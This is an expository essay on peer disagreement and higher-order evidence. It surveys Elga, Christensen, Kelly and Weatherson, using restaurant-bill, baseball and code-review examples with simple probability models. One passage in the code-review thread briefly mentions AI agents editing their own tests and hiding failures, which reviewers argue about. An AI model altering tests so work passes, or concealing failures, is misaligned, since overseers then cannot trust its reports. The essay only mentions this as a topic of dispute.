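| Chance that the diner is right | 5,100/10,100, or about 50.5% | 101/102, or about 99% |

The 100 strange cases hardly matter in the first column, because slips are so common there, but they explain nearly every disagreement in the second. Christensen accepts that even in the ordinary case the diner may favour her own answer very slightly.

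In *A vindication of the equal-weight view*, Bogardus (2009) defends equal weight but finds both Elga's and Christensen's explanations of it inadequate. Christensen's does have a limit, because the diner would lose her advantage if she could confirm that her friend was sincere, sober and paying attention. Christensen would then have to say that she should move a long way towards $45. Anyone who still thinks she may stand firm has a reason to side with Lackey and Sosa.

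An overseer cannot use personal information in this way. If the friend is in fact sincere and sober, he can reason the same way and stand by $45, but a waiter who heard only the two answers would have no reason to prefer either. A release manager should therefore be wary of treating a reviewer's refusal to change her verdict as a sign that she is right. Either reviewer may have a good reason for refusing that the manager does not have.

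### Whether equal weight would leave anyone with firm opinions

People disagree with well-informed friends about most political, moral and philosophical questions. If each of those friends is a peer, the Equal Weight View seems to require everyone to suspend judgement on nearly all of these questions. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness.

He replies that people in such disputes seldom regard each other as peers in the sense that matters. His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have already argued about whether human beings have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she does not think Beth is as likely as she is to be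 right about it.

Ann's low opinion of Beth rests on Ann's own views about the related questions. Elga rejects the objection that she should set those views aside too. He argues that too little of her moral outlook would then remain for there to be a fact about how reliable she thought Beth was. He concedes that two people who share most of their outlook and differ on only a few linked questions may have to give each other's views significant weight.

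Christensen is more willing to accept the consequence. He thinks that philosophers who disagree are fairly often peers, and that many of them should be much less confident than they are. Disagreement is common where evidence is scarce or people are bad at assessing it, and he thinks it is good to be reminded of this.

Elga's reply has the uncomfortable implication that two reviewers could both follow his rule and hardly change their minds. Suppose Ruth and Owen have argued for months about whether AI agents can be trusted to edit their own tests, whether passing tests mean much, and how often agents hide failures, and each thinks the other was wrong every time. On Elga's account, neither has to treat the other as a peer when they disagree about the next rewritten test. The release manager has no reason to adopt either reviewer's opinion of the other, and can still treat them as equals if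 their records are equally good.

### Disagreement about the Equal Weight View itself

Philosophers also disagree about the Equal Weight View, and Weatherson argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that this disagreement makes the view undermine itself. He argues that if the view is correct, its supporters should not be confident of it, because their peers reject it, but that they can follow its advice consistently only if they are certain of it.

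Weatherson's example is about baseball. Apollo, who accepts the Equal Weight View, is 70% confident that an injured player will be fit for tonight's game. His friend Telemachus, a peer about baseball, is 30% confident. The evidence supports 0.7, but Apollo moves to 0.5 as his view requires. He then learns that people he regards as peers in philosophy hold the Right Reasons View, so he lowers his credence in the Equal Weight View to 0.5 as well. On the Right Reasons View, his credence that the player will be fit should have stayed at 0.7. If he gives each view half his trust, his credence should be

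0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6

The Equal Weight View requires 0.5, but Apollo's divided opinion about that view supports 0.6.

Apollo might try to settle at 0.6. Weatherson replies that Apollo reached a credence of 0.5 in the Equal Weight View by applying the view to a dispute about itself, and his opponents reject that step too. Their credence in the view is still 0, so if he splits the difference with them again, his credence in it falls to 0.25, then to 0.125, and so on towards 0.

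In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, Elga (2010) answers this kind of endless concession by arguing that an opinion should move you only so far as it is independent of those you have already taken into account. If Apollo knows that his opponents never change their minds, their second refusal gives him no new information, so he need not concede more. The same applies to Ruth if she knows Owen is stubborn and he simply repeats his 0.2.

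In his afterthoughts, Weatherson separates the endless concessions from another argument, which does not need stubborn opponents. Suppose Apollo finds the case for the Equal Weight View so convincing that he would be certain of it if nobody disagreed. Let c be his credence in it, and suppose he is equally confident that it applies to disputes about baseball, to disputes about the view itself, and so on upwards. So far as he accepts the view, he thinks that disagreement should bring his credence in it down to 0.5. So far as he accepts the Right Reasons View instead, he thinks he should stay at 1. His opinions fit together only if

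c = 0.5 × c + 1 × (1 − c)

which gives c = 2/3. Weatherson shows that Apollo cannot do better by varying his credence from level to level, because if it rises above 2/3 at one level it must fall below 2/3 at the level beneath. So even someone who finds the arguments for the view completely compelling could not coherently give it a credence above 2/3.

Elga agrees that a view requiring compromise about everything is incoherent. Suppose the magazine *Consumer Reports* advises readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow a rival magazine, which recommends only toaster Y. Readers cannot do both, so a magazine that rates other magazines must rank itself first if its advice is to be consistent. Elga argues that the same is true of any fundamental method of responding to evidence. He concludes that a conciliatory view can exempt disputes about disagreement, and that this exemption is not arbitrary,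 since every fundamental method needs one like it.

Weatherson anticipated this exception in 2007, asking why other people may not stand firm on their own questions if supporters of equal weight may stand firm against intelligent opponents on this one. Elga can reply that Apollo can give up a belief about baseball without contradicting himself, whereas a method that recommends a rival contradicts itself. But supporters of any competing view could claim the same protection, just as the rival magazine could rank itself first. Elga's argument shows how a conciliatory view can be consistent, but its supporters still need the restaurant and horse race examples to show that it is correct.

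In *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, Blessenohl argues that the exception remains arbitrary. He rejects Elga's defence and also Pittard's, which holds that the reason for deferring to peers in ordinary disagreements does not apply to disagreements about disagreement.

Other replies do not rely on an exception. Matheson (2015), in *Epistemic Norms and Self-Defeat*, revises the conciliatory view so that a person's other evidence can cancel the reason for doubt that a disagreement gives her, even if that evidence does not show that her peer is mistaken. He thinks this stops the view from giving conflicting advice. Will Fleisher suggests that people can endorse a conciliatory view by committing themselves to it for research, without believing it. This would explain how Christensen could go on defending his position, but Apollo still needs a credence about the game. Gausselin (2024),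 in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, develops a problem with a similar structure that most of the proposed solutions do not solve.

Christensen applied the view to himself in 2007. He wrote that if half of his philosophical peers read his paper carefully and remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think they were the ones missing something, he would be less than fully rational to stay as confident as he was. He later told the magazine 3:16 AM that he was significantly less confident than he would be if all excellent epistemologists agreed with him, but probably still "a bit more confident" than his view allowed.

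His admission does not count against the view's truth. If every philosopher came to accept the Equal Weight View, its supporters could be confident of it without contradiction, but the right response to the restaurant bill would not change. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rely on the view while philosophers still disagree about it.

### A panel that disputes its own procedure

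Suppose the company adopts a rule that when two reviewers disagree, the manager takes the midpoint of their credences and merges the change only if that midpoint is above 0.75. Ruth likes the rule, but Owen thinks a single serious objection should block a payment change. If they tried to settle this by giving each proposal equal weight, they would be in Apollo's position, with only half their confidence in the rule that told them to compromise. Owen could still dispute the compromise on the same grounds.

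The panel can escape this without treating its rule as beyond question. Elga's exception is for fundamental methods, which he defines as those that no other method governs or evaluates. A review rule is not fundamental, because the company can test it. It can apply each proposed rule to the reviewers' original verdicts in past disputes and count how many of the changes that later caused trouble the rule would have let through. It will know less about the changes it blocked, since those never ran.

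In the meantime, the reviewers can keep using the existing rule for disputes about code and leave disputes about the rule itself to the manager. They should also raise objections to the rule between reviews. If Owen challenges it only when it is about to overrule him, he is probably relying on his reading of the change under review, and Ruth can reasonably ask whether he would object if the midpoint had favored his view.

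## Whether a verdict replaces the evidence it was based on

Kelly objects that the Equal Weight View moves Ruth and Owen to 0.5 whatever the log contains. Suppose again that the log supports Owen's 0.2 and Ruth has overrated the passing tests. Before they compare notes, Ruth should lower her figure a lot and Owen should keep his. But once they hear each other's figures, the Equal Weight View requires each of them to move by 0.3.

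Kelly agrees that Ruth should become less confident and even accepts that Owen should move a little, but he objects to their moving equally far. After they have talked, each of them has three pieces of evidence: the log, Ruth's response of 0.8, and Owen's response of 0.2. Before they talked, the log alone settled what they should believe, and they still have it. Kelly finds it mysterious that the log should stop counting because two people have formed opinions about it.

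Kelly compares the case to a conflict within one person's beliefs. Someone who notices that two of her beliefs contradict each other has to give up at least one, but not necessarily both. If her evidence supports one well and the other badly, she can keep the first. A rule that made her drop both without considering the evidence for either would be a bad rule, and Kelly thinks the Equal Weight View is much the same rule applied to two people. A defender of the view could answer that she may keep the better-supported belief only if she can tell which one it is, and that Ruth and Owen disagree about which of their beliefs is better supported.

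### Two reviewers who are both wrong

Kelly also describes two peers who both accept the Equal Weight View and both misread their evidence. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in a claim, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8, which the Equal Weight View now counts as the reasonable credence for both. Kelly imagines each asking what the other's confidence is based on, and each reciting the same evidence, which counts against the claim. He doubts that two people can make a baseless opinion rational just by finding that they share it.

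He argues that the same problem arises for a single person. Once a reviewer notices that her credence is 0.7, she has one verdict to average, her own. If two, three or four verdicts replace the evidence, it seems arbitrary to deny that one does. But then 0.7 would be the rational credence for her simply because she holds it, and 0.6 would have been rational if she had arrived at that instead. It would follow that a generally competent person could never read a file unreasonably.

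A defender of equal weight might reply that splitting the difference is necessary for a rational belief but not sufficient. On this view, the two peers at 0.8 responded properly to each other, but their belief is irrational because they first misread the evidence. Kelly answers by returning to the case where only one person is wrong, in which Ruth and Owen both end at 0.5 with the same evidence. The reply implies that Owen's 0.5 is rational and Ruth's is not. Kelly finds it hard to believe that two people could hold the same credence on the same evidence and only one of them be reasonable.

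Kelly also considers the philosopher Jim Pryor's suggestion that the Equal Weight View applies only to people who have read their evidence correctly. The view would then require Owen to compromise with Ruth, who misread the evidence, but would not require Ruth to compromise with Owen. Kelly sees no reason why misreading the evidence should exempt someone from compromising.

Christensen defends the idea that compromise is not enough for rationality. He says that a rule about disagreement covers how to respond to one piece of evidence, a peer's dissent, and that it can't be expected to undo every mistake a person has already made.

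He also denies that Ruth and Owen are in the same position at 0.5, because a verdict counts differently for the person who gave it. If you do a sum and get 43, learning that a reliable friend also got 43 is a reason to become more confident, but noticing that you got 43 yourself is not. Ruth and Owen both have the log, which supports 0.2. Owen also has Ruth's dissent, which is a reason for him to move upwards, while Ruth has Owen's verdict, which is a further reason for her to move towards 0.2. Apart from her own mistake, nothing she knows favours a figure as high as 0.5.

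This answers Kelly's complaint that the log has become irrelevant, but it makes the Equal Weight View less useful to Ruth because the view no longer determines what she should believe all things considered. Christensen is not sure that any credence would be fully rational for her until she corrects her original mistake. Since neither reviewer knows who made the mistake, neither knows whether moving to 0.5 is enough.

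### From the Right Reasons View to the Total Evidence View

Kelly once held a stronger position, the Right Reasons View. Kelly (2006) argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that once a person has thoroughly examined the evidence, a peer's disagreement does not in itself make it less rational for her to keep her belief. On this view, Owen may stay at 0.2.

The usual objection is that peers are in symmetrical positions, so neither has a reason to prefer their own opinion. Kelly replied that the symmetry holds only until they read the file. After that, one may have read it better than the other, which is relevant to whom to believe. Two equally strong chess players don't draw every game, and Owen can similarly think that Ruth read this file less well than he did while still regarding her as a peer.

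Ruth can reason in the same way. Kelly accepted this and said that who is being reasonable typically depends on who has judged the evidence correctly. He admitted that this is often hard to determine.

Kelly also argued that it should not matter much whether anyone actually disagrees. He compared two worlds with exactly the same arguments about a philosophical puzzle. In one, experts are evenly divided, and in the other, everyone who has studied the puzzle favours the same side. He thought it very doubtful that a student who worked through all the arguments should reach different conclusions in the two worlds. After all, if everyone agreed only because a tyrant had killed those on the other side, their agreement would be no evidence at all.

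The tyrant is a good example of agreement with an irrelevant cause. The other case is less convincing, because if many able people work through the arguments separately and all find the same side stronger, chance is an unlikely explanation. Kelly himself later gave such agreement more weight.

In his later paper, Kelly imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture alone in her study. The proof is sound, she recognises this, and she is practically certain of the result. She shows it to a colleague she respects, who examines it carefully and declares it unsound. She consults a second, third and fourth colleague separately, and they reach the same conclusion, as eventually does every other mathematician. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, even though she is right.

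Kelly adds that the first colleague's verdict must already have made some difference. If she could ignore it, she would enter the second colleague's office as confident as she had entered the first. By the same reasoning, she could then ignore the second verdict and those of everyone else in the profession. Kelly explains that people have some ability to recognise when they have read evidence correctly, but that this ability is fallible. Someone who gives a peer's verdict no weight is treating it as certain that the peer made the mistake.

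Kelly therefore rejected both the Right Reasons View and the Equal Weight View, and adopted the Total Evidence View, on which the original evidence and the verdicts both count. Their relative weight varies from case to case. When the diner's friend announces a share of $450, the printed total outweighs his verdict almost completely. Kelly thinks this explains why the diner can dismiss his verdict, without the special explanations that Elga and Christensen give. If very many peers reach their verdicts independently, the verdicts outweigh almost any original evidence.

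Kelly applies this even to shared mistakes. He accepts that if many reliable people independently commit the same fallacy and then learn that they agree, it will usually be reasonable for them to believe the conclusion. This weakens his objection about the peers at 0.7 and 0.9, because two people who confirm each other's mistake have the same kind of support as two hundred, though less of it.

Kelly gives a further reason for treating verdicts as one kind of evidence among others. He imagines building a forecasting machine that enters a certain state before rain. The machine is right 70% of the time, and so are he and his peers. On the Equal Weight View, a peer's forecast could override any amount of other evidence, while the machine's state would just be weighed with the rest of the evidence. Kelly sees no basis for this difference, because both are useful only to the extent that they correlate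 with rain.

He also denies that the close horse race supports the Equal Weight View. The two spectators begin with different evidence, because each saw a different horse appear to win. When they talk, each gains new evidence as strong as their own, and the combined evidence favours neither horse. They should therefore suspend judgement on the Total Evidence View as well. Ruth and Owen gain no such evidence about the code, because both have already read the log.

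### When balanced verdicts can still change a credence

Kelly thinks Owen should move from 0.2 part of the way towards 0.5, even though the two verdicts are about equally strong and point in opposite directions. On Kelly's view, the verdicts don't quite cancel out, because a larger share of Owen's total evidence now favours suspending judgement.

Christensen accepts that reasoning for a third reviewer who reads the log, correctly takes it to support 0.2, and then hears one verdict that agrees with hers and one that doesn't. She should end below 0.5. But he thinks the reasoning fails for Owen, because Owen cannot use his own verdict to check his reading. His only check is Ruth's verdict, which disagrees with his.

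Christensen uses an example to show that balanced evidence can do more than dilute other evidence. A museum visitor sees a painting that looks like a plain red rectangle. On the way out, the visitor reads that the artist painted half the canvases red and half white, and lit the white ones to look just like the red ones. The notice favours neither colour, but after reading it, the painting's red appearance no longer gives the visitor any reason to think it is red rather than white, because it would have looked the same either way.

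Ruth's dissent may affect how Owen reads the log, just as the notice affects how the visitor sees the painting. If the log would probably have looked bad to him even if it were fine, his impression is weak evidence that it is bad. If he can plainly see that a test failed, her dissent should influence him less. Weatherson's work on screening off describes these possibilities more precisely.

### Three ways to count a log and a judgement

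One fact screens off another when it makes the other uninformative. More exactly, suppose B is evidence for A, so that learning B raises the probability of A. C screens off B if, once C is known, learning B makes no further difference:

P(A | B) > P(A), but P(A | B and C) = P(A | C)

Weatherson, who takes the idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, illustrates it with the example of a detective. A suspect's fingerprints at the scene are evidence of guilt because they show that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there when the crime was committed, the fingerprints add no further evidence of guilt.

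He also gives a real example from the 2008 American presidential election. Voters in Massachusetts were much more likely than voters in Alabama to choose Barack Obama, so a voter's state was good evidence of their choice. But polls found that voters who supported abortion rights backed Obama at about the same rate in both states, a little under two to one. If someone already knew that a voter supported abortion rights, learning the voter's state didn't help predict their choice.

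Suppose Ruth has read the log, judged that the change is safe, and knows that she is generally a sensible judge of such changes. She might have two pieces of evidence, the log and the fact that a sensible person judged the change safe. Or she might have only one, because one of these screens off the other, meaning that the other adds no further support once the first is taken into account. Weatherson uses the name "judgments screen evidence" for the principle that the judgement screens off the log. The converse principle is that the log screens off the judgement.

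A screening principle is appealing because, if one screens off the other, Ruth can accept that both her judgement and the log are evidence without adding them together. Another person could reasonably treat her judgement as evidence, so it seems wrong to say that it has no force. But she based it on the log, so counting both looks like counting the log twice. She can't ignore the log either, since people should not ignore evidence they have.

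The three ways of counting lead to different answers when the log supports 0.2 and the reviewers are at 0.8 and 0.2:

| What the reviewers should count | Credence after the disagreement | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| The two verdicts, which screen off the log | 0.5 | Equal Weight |
| The log, which screens off the verdicts | 0.2 | Right Reasons |
| The log and the verdicts | Between 0.2 and 0.5 | Total Evidence |

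### Whether equal weight depends on screening off the evidence

Weatherson argues that the Equal Weight View has little to support it unless judgements screen evidence. If they don't, Owen can still appeal to the log after judging it, and can use it to conclude that Ruth has misread it. The independence requirement forbids this, but Weatherson thinks the best explanation of why it is wrong would be that Owen's judgement has screened off the log. Owen would be like a detective who knows that both suspects were at the scene and still cites one suspect's fingerprints there as evidence against him.

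Even if Owen goes on treating Ruth as a peer, counting the log alongside both their verdicts creates a problem. The verdicts cancel out, so the log decides the result. Owen can therefore give Ruth's verdict exactly as much weight as his own and still end up on his own side of 0.5.

A supporter of equal weight can reply that Ruth's verdict both counts against Owen's and gives him reason to doubt that the log supports what he thought it did. The museum notice has this second effect. Weatherson accepts that such doubt is usually enough to make a belief unjustified, but he makes an exception for the most basic steps in reasoning, such as going from "it is not the case that the test did not run" to "the test ran". People need not justify these steps before taking them, because otherwise each justification would need another. He therefore thinks a weak reason for doubt does not always oblige people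 to stop taking such steps.

Judging what a rewritten test indicates is not a basic step of this kind. So Weatherson's own account leaves room for the reply in a dispute like Ruth and Owen's. Christensen's account also reaches equal weight without saying that Owen's judgement replaces the log. On that account, Owen's evidence is the log and Ruth's dissent, and his own verdict adds nothing to it. The dissent can take him to 0.5 by weakening his confidence in his reading of the log, so no extra evidence remains to break the tie. Weatherson has shown that equal weight needs some explanation of why the log no longer favours Owen's side, but the claim that judgements screen off the evidence is only one possible explanation.

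### Objections to letting judgements screen evidence

Weatherson's first direct objection to the principle concerns a doctor, Helen, who has been on duty for 12 hours. Helen knows that doctors at that stage of a shift are typically too cautious. She concludes that 100 micrograms of a drug would probably help a patient in some discomfort. The drug would do harm if the symptoms had certain other realistic causes, which further tests could rule out.

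If Helen's judgement screened off the medical evidence, she could argue that she thinks the drug is probably right, that drowsy doctors like her are too cautious, and that the drug is therefore even more likely to be right than she thought. She could then prescribe it without the tests. Weatherson calls this a horrible breach of good medical practice. The symptoms still fit a dangerous explanation, and the fact that drowsy doctors are too cautious does not rule it out.

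The example is useful because facts about the reasoner would raise her confidence, whereas in the cases people usually discuss, they lower it. But the example does not clearly refute the principle. Helen might be right to become more confident and still be wrong to skip the tests, if the tests are easy and the possible harm is serious. Weatherson says that a doctor's duty of care can require more than a justified belief before acting, and his opponents can use the same point to explain why Helen should wait.

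Weatherson also raises a problem about arithmetic. Standard Bayesian theory requires a credence of 1 in every mathematical truth. If a person's judgement that 70 × 0.6 = 42 replaced her grounds for it, then evidence that she was bad at arithmetic should lower her credence below 1, which the theory forbids. He does not press this objection, because the theory itself may be wrong.

His other main objection is that the principle leads to a regress. Ruth judges the log, and her judgement screens off the log. She then considers what her having made this judgement supports, and forms a second judgement. By the same principle, the second judgement screens off the first, a third screens off the second, and so on, until all of Ruth's evidence is screened off.

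One way out is to say that a rational person makes only those judgements that she would still endorse on learning that she had made them. All her later judgements would then agree with the first, and the regress would do no harm. Weatherson replies with someone who is good at predicting baseball games but knows that she is slightly overconfident. When she gives a team a credence of x, the credence that this fact supports is

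y = x + sin(2πx)/50

If she says 0.75, she should correct it to 0.73, and if she says 0.25, she should correct it to 0.27. Only 0, 1/2 and 1 need no correction, so if she could hold only credences that needed none, she would be limited to those three. But when a much stronger team is playing at home, she should clearly be confident, though not certain, that it will win.

The other way out is to stop at the first step, so that Ruth's judgement screens off the log but no later judgement screens off hers. Weatherson doesn't see what could justify stopping there. In his example, everyone knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person says that there are four pieces of fruit and another says five, while two onlookers disagree about how those two people should respond to each other. Elga's exception for disputes about disagreement would have the person who said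 four partly defer, while the onlooker with the right theory stands firm on a difficult philosophical question. Weatherson thinks that if anyone should stand firm, it is the person who added the fruit correctly.

Code reviewers sometimes have a reason to correct a verdict only once. Suppose the company's records show that when Ruth says a change is 80% likely to be safe, it proves safe 75% of the time. She can lower her estimate to 75%, and she need not correct that figure in the same way, because the records cover her first verdicts. If the company then tracked her corrected estimates and found them accurate, they would need no further correction.

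But this defence makes the verdict's authority depend on the records, and it doesn't show that Ruth can disregard the log. If the log contains an unusually clear failure, her average accuracy on ordinary logs is a poor guide to what she should believe about this one.

### The case for letting evidence screen off judgements

In *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson (2019) later defended the converse principle, that the reasons behind a judgement screen off the judgement. He argues that only this principle gives a well-motivated way to stop such regresses. If the log screens off Ruth's judgement about it, no series of judgements can begin to displace the log. He proposes that people who disagree should pool their reasons and believe what those reasons support, instead of averaging their verdicts, though he notes that the two methods often give the same result in practice.

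The principle is easiest to understand through a chain of causes. Whether the change is safe affects what the code and the log contain, and these affect what a reviewer concludes:

safe or unsafe → code and log → reviewer's verdict

If safety influences Owen's verdict only through the code and the log, then someone who already knows exactly what these indicate learns nothing more about safety from Owen:

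P(safe | code, log and Owen's verdict) = P(safe | code and log)

However, someone who knows only Owen's verdict can still learn from the log, because the verdict is a brief and possibly mistaken summary of it. A patient with no medical training has good reason to care which specialist read her scan, and more reason than a second specialist who has studied the same scan.

The argument has limits. A listener who cannot follow a technical case gets little from hearing it and still has to rely on the expert's standing. An expert may also know of counterevidence that is not in the file, so her verdict can carry information about safety that the file lacks. Judging how much a piece of evidence proves also sometimes takes long experience, which a beginner cannot get by reading the same page. An expert's agreement can therefore still count for something after she has explained all her reasons, though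 a strong enough argument will outweigh it.

Kelly suggested a similar idea while defending the Right Reasons View. Insurers charge teenage drivers more because teenagers, as a group, drive more recklessly. An insurer who could observe exactly how recklessly one teenager drove would not need to know the driver's age. Kelly wrote that having all of a peer's evidence might likewise screen off the fact that the peer believes what she does.

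Kelly also thought it would be odd to count Ruth's belief as a further reason. If Ruth listed her reasons for thinking the change safe, she would mention the tests and the code, but not her belief that it is safe. If Owen has considered everything on her list and then adds her belief, he seems to be counting her reasons twice. Kelly did not consider this argument decisive even then, and in his later paper he concluded that a peer's verdict usually does matter to someone with the same evidence.

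The insurer in the example can observe the recklessness directly. Owen can read the log, but he can only judge what it supports, and his judgement may be wrong. Kelly makes a related point about the two thermometers. Their owners cannot see inside them, but peers who have explained their reasoning can see how each of them reached a verdict. Kelly recognises the possible objection that peers cannot reliably tell faulty reasoning from sound reasoning, and the argument then depends on how well they can.

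### A model with fallible readers

A small model with invented numbers makes this dependence exact. Suppose every file is either favourable or unfavourable, and the two kinds are equally common. When the file is favourable, the change is safe 90% of the time, and when it is unfavourable, 10% of the time. Each reader classifies a file correctly with probability 0.8. Once the kind of file is fixed, one reader's mistakes have no connection with another's. For anyone using the model,

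P(safe) = 0.9 × P(favourable) + 0.1 × P(unfavourable)

A reader who is certain that the file is favourable has a credence of 0.9 that the change is safe. If a peer says that the file is unfavourable, she stays at 0.9, because she already knows what kind of file it is and the peer's verdict adds no further evidence about whether the change is safe.

Ruth knows only that she read the file as favourable and that she is right 80% of the time. Her credence that the change is safe is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If Owen reads the file as unfavourable, the odds that it is favourable fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and her credence falls to 0.5. If he reads it as favourable, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and her credence rises to about 0.85.

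| What Ruth knows | Probability that the file is favourable | Credence that the change is safe |
|---|---|---|
| She read it as favourable | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Owen disagreed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Owen agreed | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Owen disagreed, then an independent check that is right 95% of the time came out favourable | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| The file is certainly favourable | 1.00 | 0.90 |

When Owen agrees with Ruth's credence of 0.74, averaging would leave it unchanged, but his agreement is evidence that she did not make a mistake. Christensen makes the same point about someone who is 0.92 confident and learns that a peer is 0.91 confident. He thinks her credence should go up, and that giving a peer equal weight does not always mean averaging.

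Kelly's worry about shared mistakes also applies in the model. Two readers will sometimes both misread an unfavourable file and, on finding that they agree, raise their confidence to 0.85, when someone who knew the file was unfavourable would be at 0.1. But among pairs who agree that a file is favourable, only one in 17 has made this mistake, and no pair can tell from its agreement alone whether it has.

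The independent check in the table brings Ruth back to 0.86 because the first two readings cancelled out. If both reviewers had read the file as unfavourable, a favourable result from the same check would leave her at only about 0.53, because two readers who are each right 80% of the time nearly offset one check that is right 95% of the time. Neither the check nor the verdicts make the other irrelevant, so she has to count both.

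Whether the evidence screens off the verdicts or the verdicts screen off the evidence therefore depends on how reliably Ruth can still read the file. If she could now read it perfectly, it would screen off every verdict. If rereading it would only repeat her first impression, it would add nothing to the verdicts she already has, and she would stay at 0.5. Between these extremes, both the new reading and the verdicts matter, as we would expect on the Total Evidence View.

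Kelly's mathematician fits the same pattern. Suppose the proof had an even chance of being sound before anyone checked it, her own check is right 99% of the time, and each colleague's check is right 80% of the time. After her check finds the proof sound, her confidence in it is 0.99. One colleague's rejection lowers that to about 0.96, and four independent rejections lower it to about 0.28. She could ignore all the rejections if she were infallible.

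A defender of the Right Reasons View would say that the model misdescribes Ruth's evidence. In the model, she reasons from the fact that she read the file as favourable, which could be true even if the file was unfavourable. The defender would say her evidence is the file itself. If it is favourable and she has read it correctly, she should be at 0.9 whether or not Owen agrees. If it is unfavourable, she should have been at 0.1 all along. The figures of 0.74 and 0.5 would suit someone who had lost the file and remembered only her conclusion. Kelly allows that 0.5 may be reasonable for two people who have forgotten their evidence and kept their verdicts, so the dispute is over whether the model also applies to a reader who still has the file.

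The Right Reasons answer has a drawback that is easier to see over many files. In 1,000 files, the two readers can expect to disagree about 320, and each time exactly one of them is right. Under this view, only the reader who is right should stand firm. But in each disagreement, both readers think they have read the file correctly. Someone who knows the answer can therefore use the view to assess the readers, but it doesn't help a reader find out whether she should stand firm.

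Its defender can answer that a correct reading gives someone a better grasp of the evidence than a mistaken one, even if both feel equally convincing. Within the model, this would matter if people who were right the first time were more likely than people who were wrong to reach the same verdict when they reread the file. Suppose the first group does so 95% of the time and the second 60% of the time. If Ruth rereads the file after the disagreement and again finds it favourable, the odds that it is favourable rise from 1 to about 1.6 (0.95/0.60), and her credence that the change is safe rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. A favourable reading from the independent checker would have raised her credence to 0.86. If Owen also rereads the file, with the same chances of repeating himself, and again finds it unfavourable, both return to 0.5.

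## What to believe when you may have misread the evidence

Rereading the log helps Ruth only if she can read it reliably, and she may have a specific reason to doubt that she can. If she does, she can follow the advice "believe what the evidence supports" only by relying on the reading she doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an eyewitness who confidently identifies a person she saw up close, then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially when they were under stress. It seems she should doubt her identification, but it is hard to say what would justify discarding what she saw.

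### A logic puzzle and a cup of coffee

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a case in which the first-order evidence could not be stronger. A volunteer joins an experiment on a drug that impairs reasoning about simple logic puzzles. The drug affects about 80% of people, who understand the puzzles and feel normal but almost always reach the wrong answer. The experimenters show the volunteer videos of people defending absurd answers with complete confidence. She drinks a coffee, and before handing out any pills, the experimenters give her a practice question. They tell her that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, then ask which of these must be true: he is fierce, he is not fierce, he is a bull, or he is not a bull.

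She answers, correctly, that only the last must be true. If Ferdinand were a bull, he would be fierce, which would make him a fierce bull. The experimenters then tell her that the coffee contained the drug.

Christensen thinks she should become much less confident, even if she is immune. He asks anyone who disagrees whether it would be reasonable for her to bet heavily on her answer. He also imagines that she was working out a dose for a critically ill patient, and asks whether she could responsibly write the prescription without having someone else check the dose.

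She might argue that she can see her answer is right, that susceptible people almost never get the right answer, and that she must therefore be immune. Christensen points out that this argument is not circular in any familiar way, since none of its premises assumes she is immune. But he imagines the people in the videos using the same argument to defend answers that were plainly wrong.

The puzzle still entails her answer, however, and no further information can weaken an entailment. Christensen shows how unusual this is with the example of a juror who has very strong evidence that a man called Jocko committed a murder. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin who fits the evidence equally well, she can give every piece of evidence its full weight and still become less confident, because the evidence as a whole no longer points to Jocko. If she learns instead that someone has slipped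 her a drug that distorts judgements about what best explains the evidence, the case against Jocko is as strong as before. To become less confident, she has to set aside reasons that she still has and that may be good.

Christensen calls this "bracketing" and thinks it is the best the volunteer can do, though she falls short of an ideal by not believing what her evidence strongly supports. He has found that people disagree about how confident she should be in her answer. Some think no more than 20%, some think she should stay fully confident, and others choose a figure in between.

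### "T, but my overall evidence does not support T"

Let T be the volunteer's answer, that Ferdinand is not a bull. After hearing about the coffee, she might be tempted to think "T, but my overall evidence does not support T". This resembles the philosopher G. E. Moore's famous sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but nobody could sensibly assert. Philosophers use the term "epistemic akrasia" for believing something while also believing that it is irrational to do so.

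Feldman thinks the volunteer cannot reasonably accept the sentence. In *Respecting the Evidence* (2005), he requires people's beliefs to match what their evidence indicates that it supports. The news about the coffee indicates that she has probably misjudged what the puzzle supports, so she should give up T. In *Evidentialism, higher-order evidence, and disagreement* (2009), he argues that disagreement needs no special principle. Owen's verdict becomes part of Ruth's evidence, and she should believe whatever her evidence supports on balance.

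Weatherson objects that the volunteer's evidence still includes the two statements about bulls, which entail T. The news about the drug gives her no reason to think that logic works differently. He argues that the news could remove her grounds for T only if her judgement had screened off the puzzle, and he rejects the principle that judgements screen off the evidence they are based on.

In *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, Lasonen-Aarnio argues that the volunteer could be right to accept both halves of the sentence. What a body of evidence supports is a matter of fact, and people can have misleading evidence about it, just as they can about whether a glass contains gin or petrol. Suppose someone's evidence makes T likely but also makes it likely that her evidence does not support T. If she matches each belief to the evidence, she will believe both T and that her evidence does not support T.

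A stricter rule does not remove the problem. Suppose a person may believe T only if her evidence makes T likely and leaves at most a 50% chance that T is not likely on that evidence. Lasonen-Aarnio describes someone who passes this test because that chance is only 30%, but whose evidence makes it 95% likely that the chance is above 50%. The rule allows her to believe T and also to believe that the rule forbids her to believe T. In *Higher‐Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014), Lasonen-Aarnio examined ways of building exceptions for such doubts into the rules of rational belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on higher-order evidence explains that each exception is itself a rule that someone could have reason to doubt, so one must either keep adding exceptions forever or accept a rule that no doubt can defeat.

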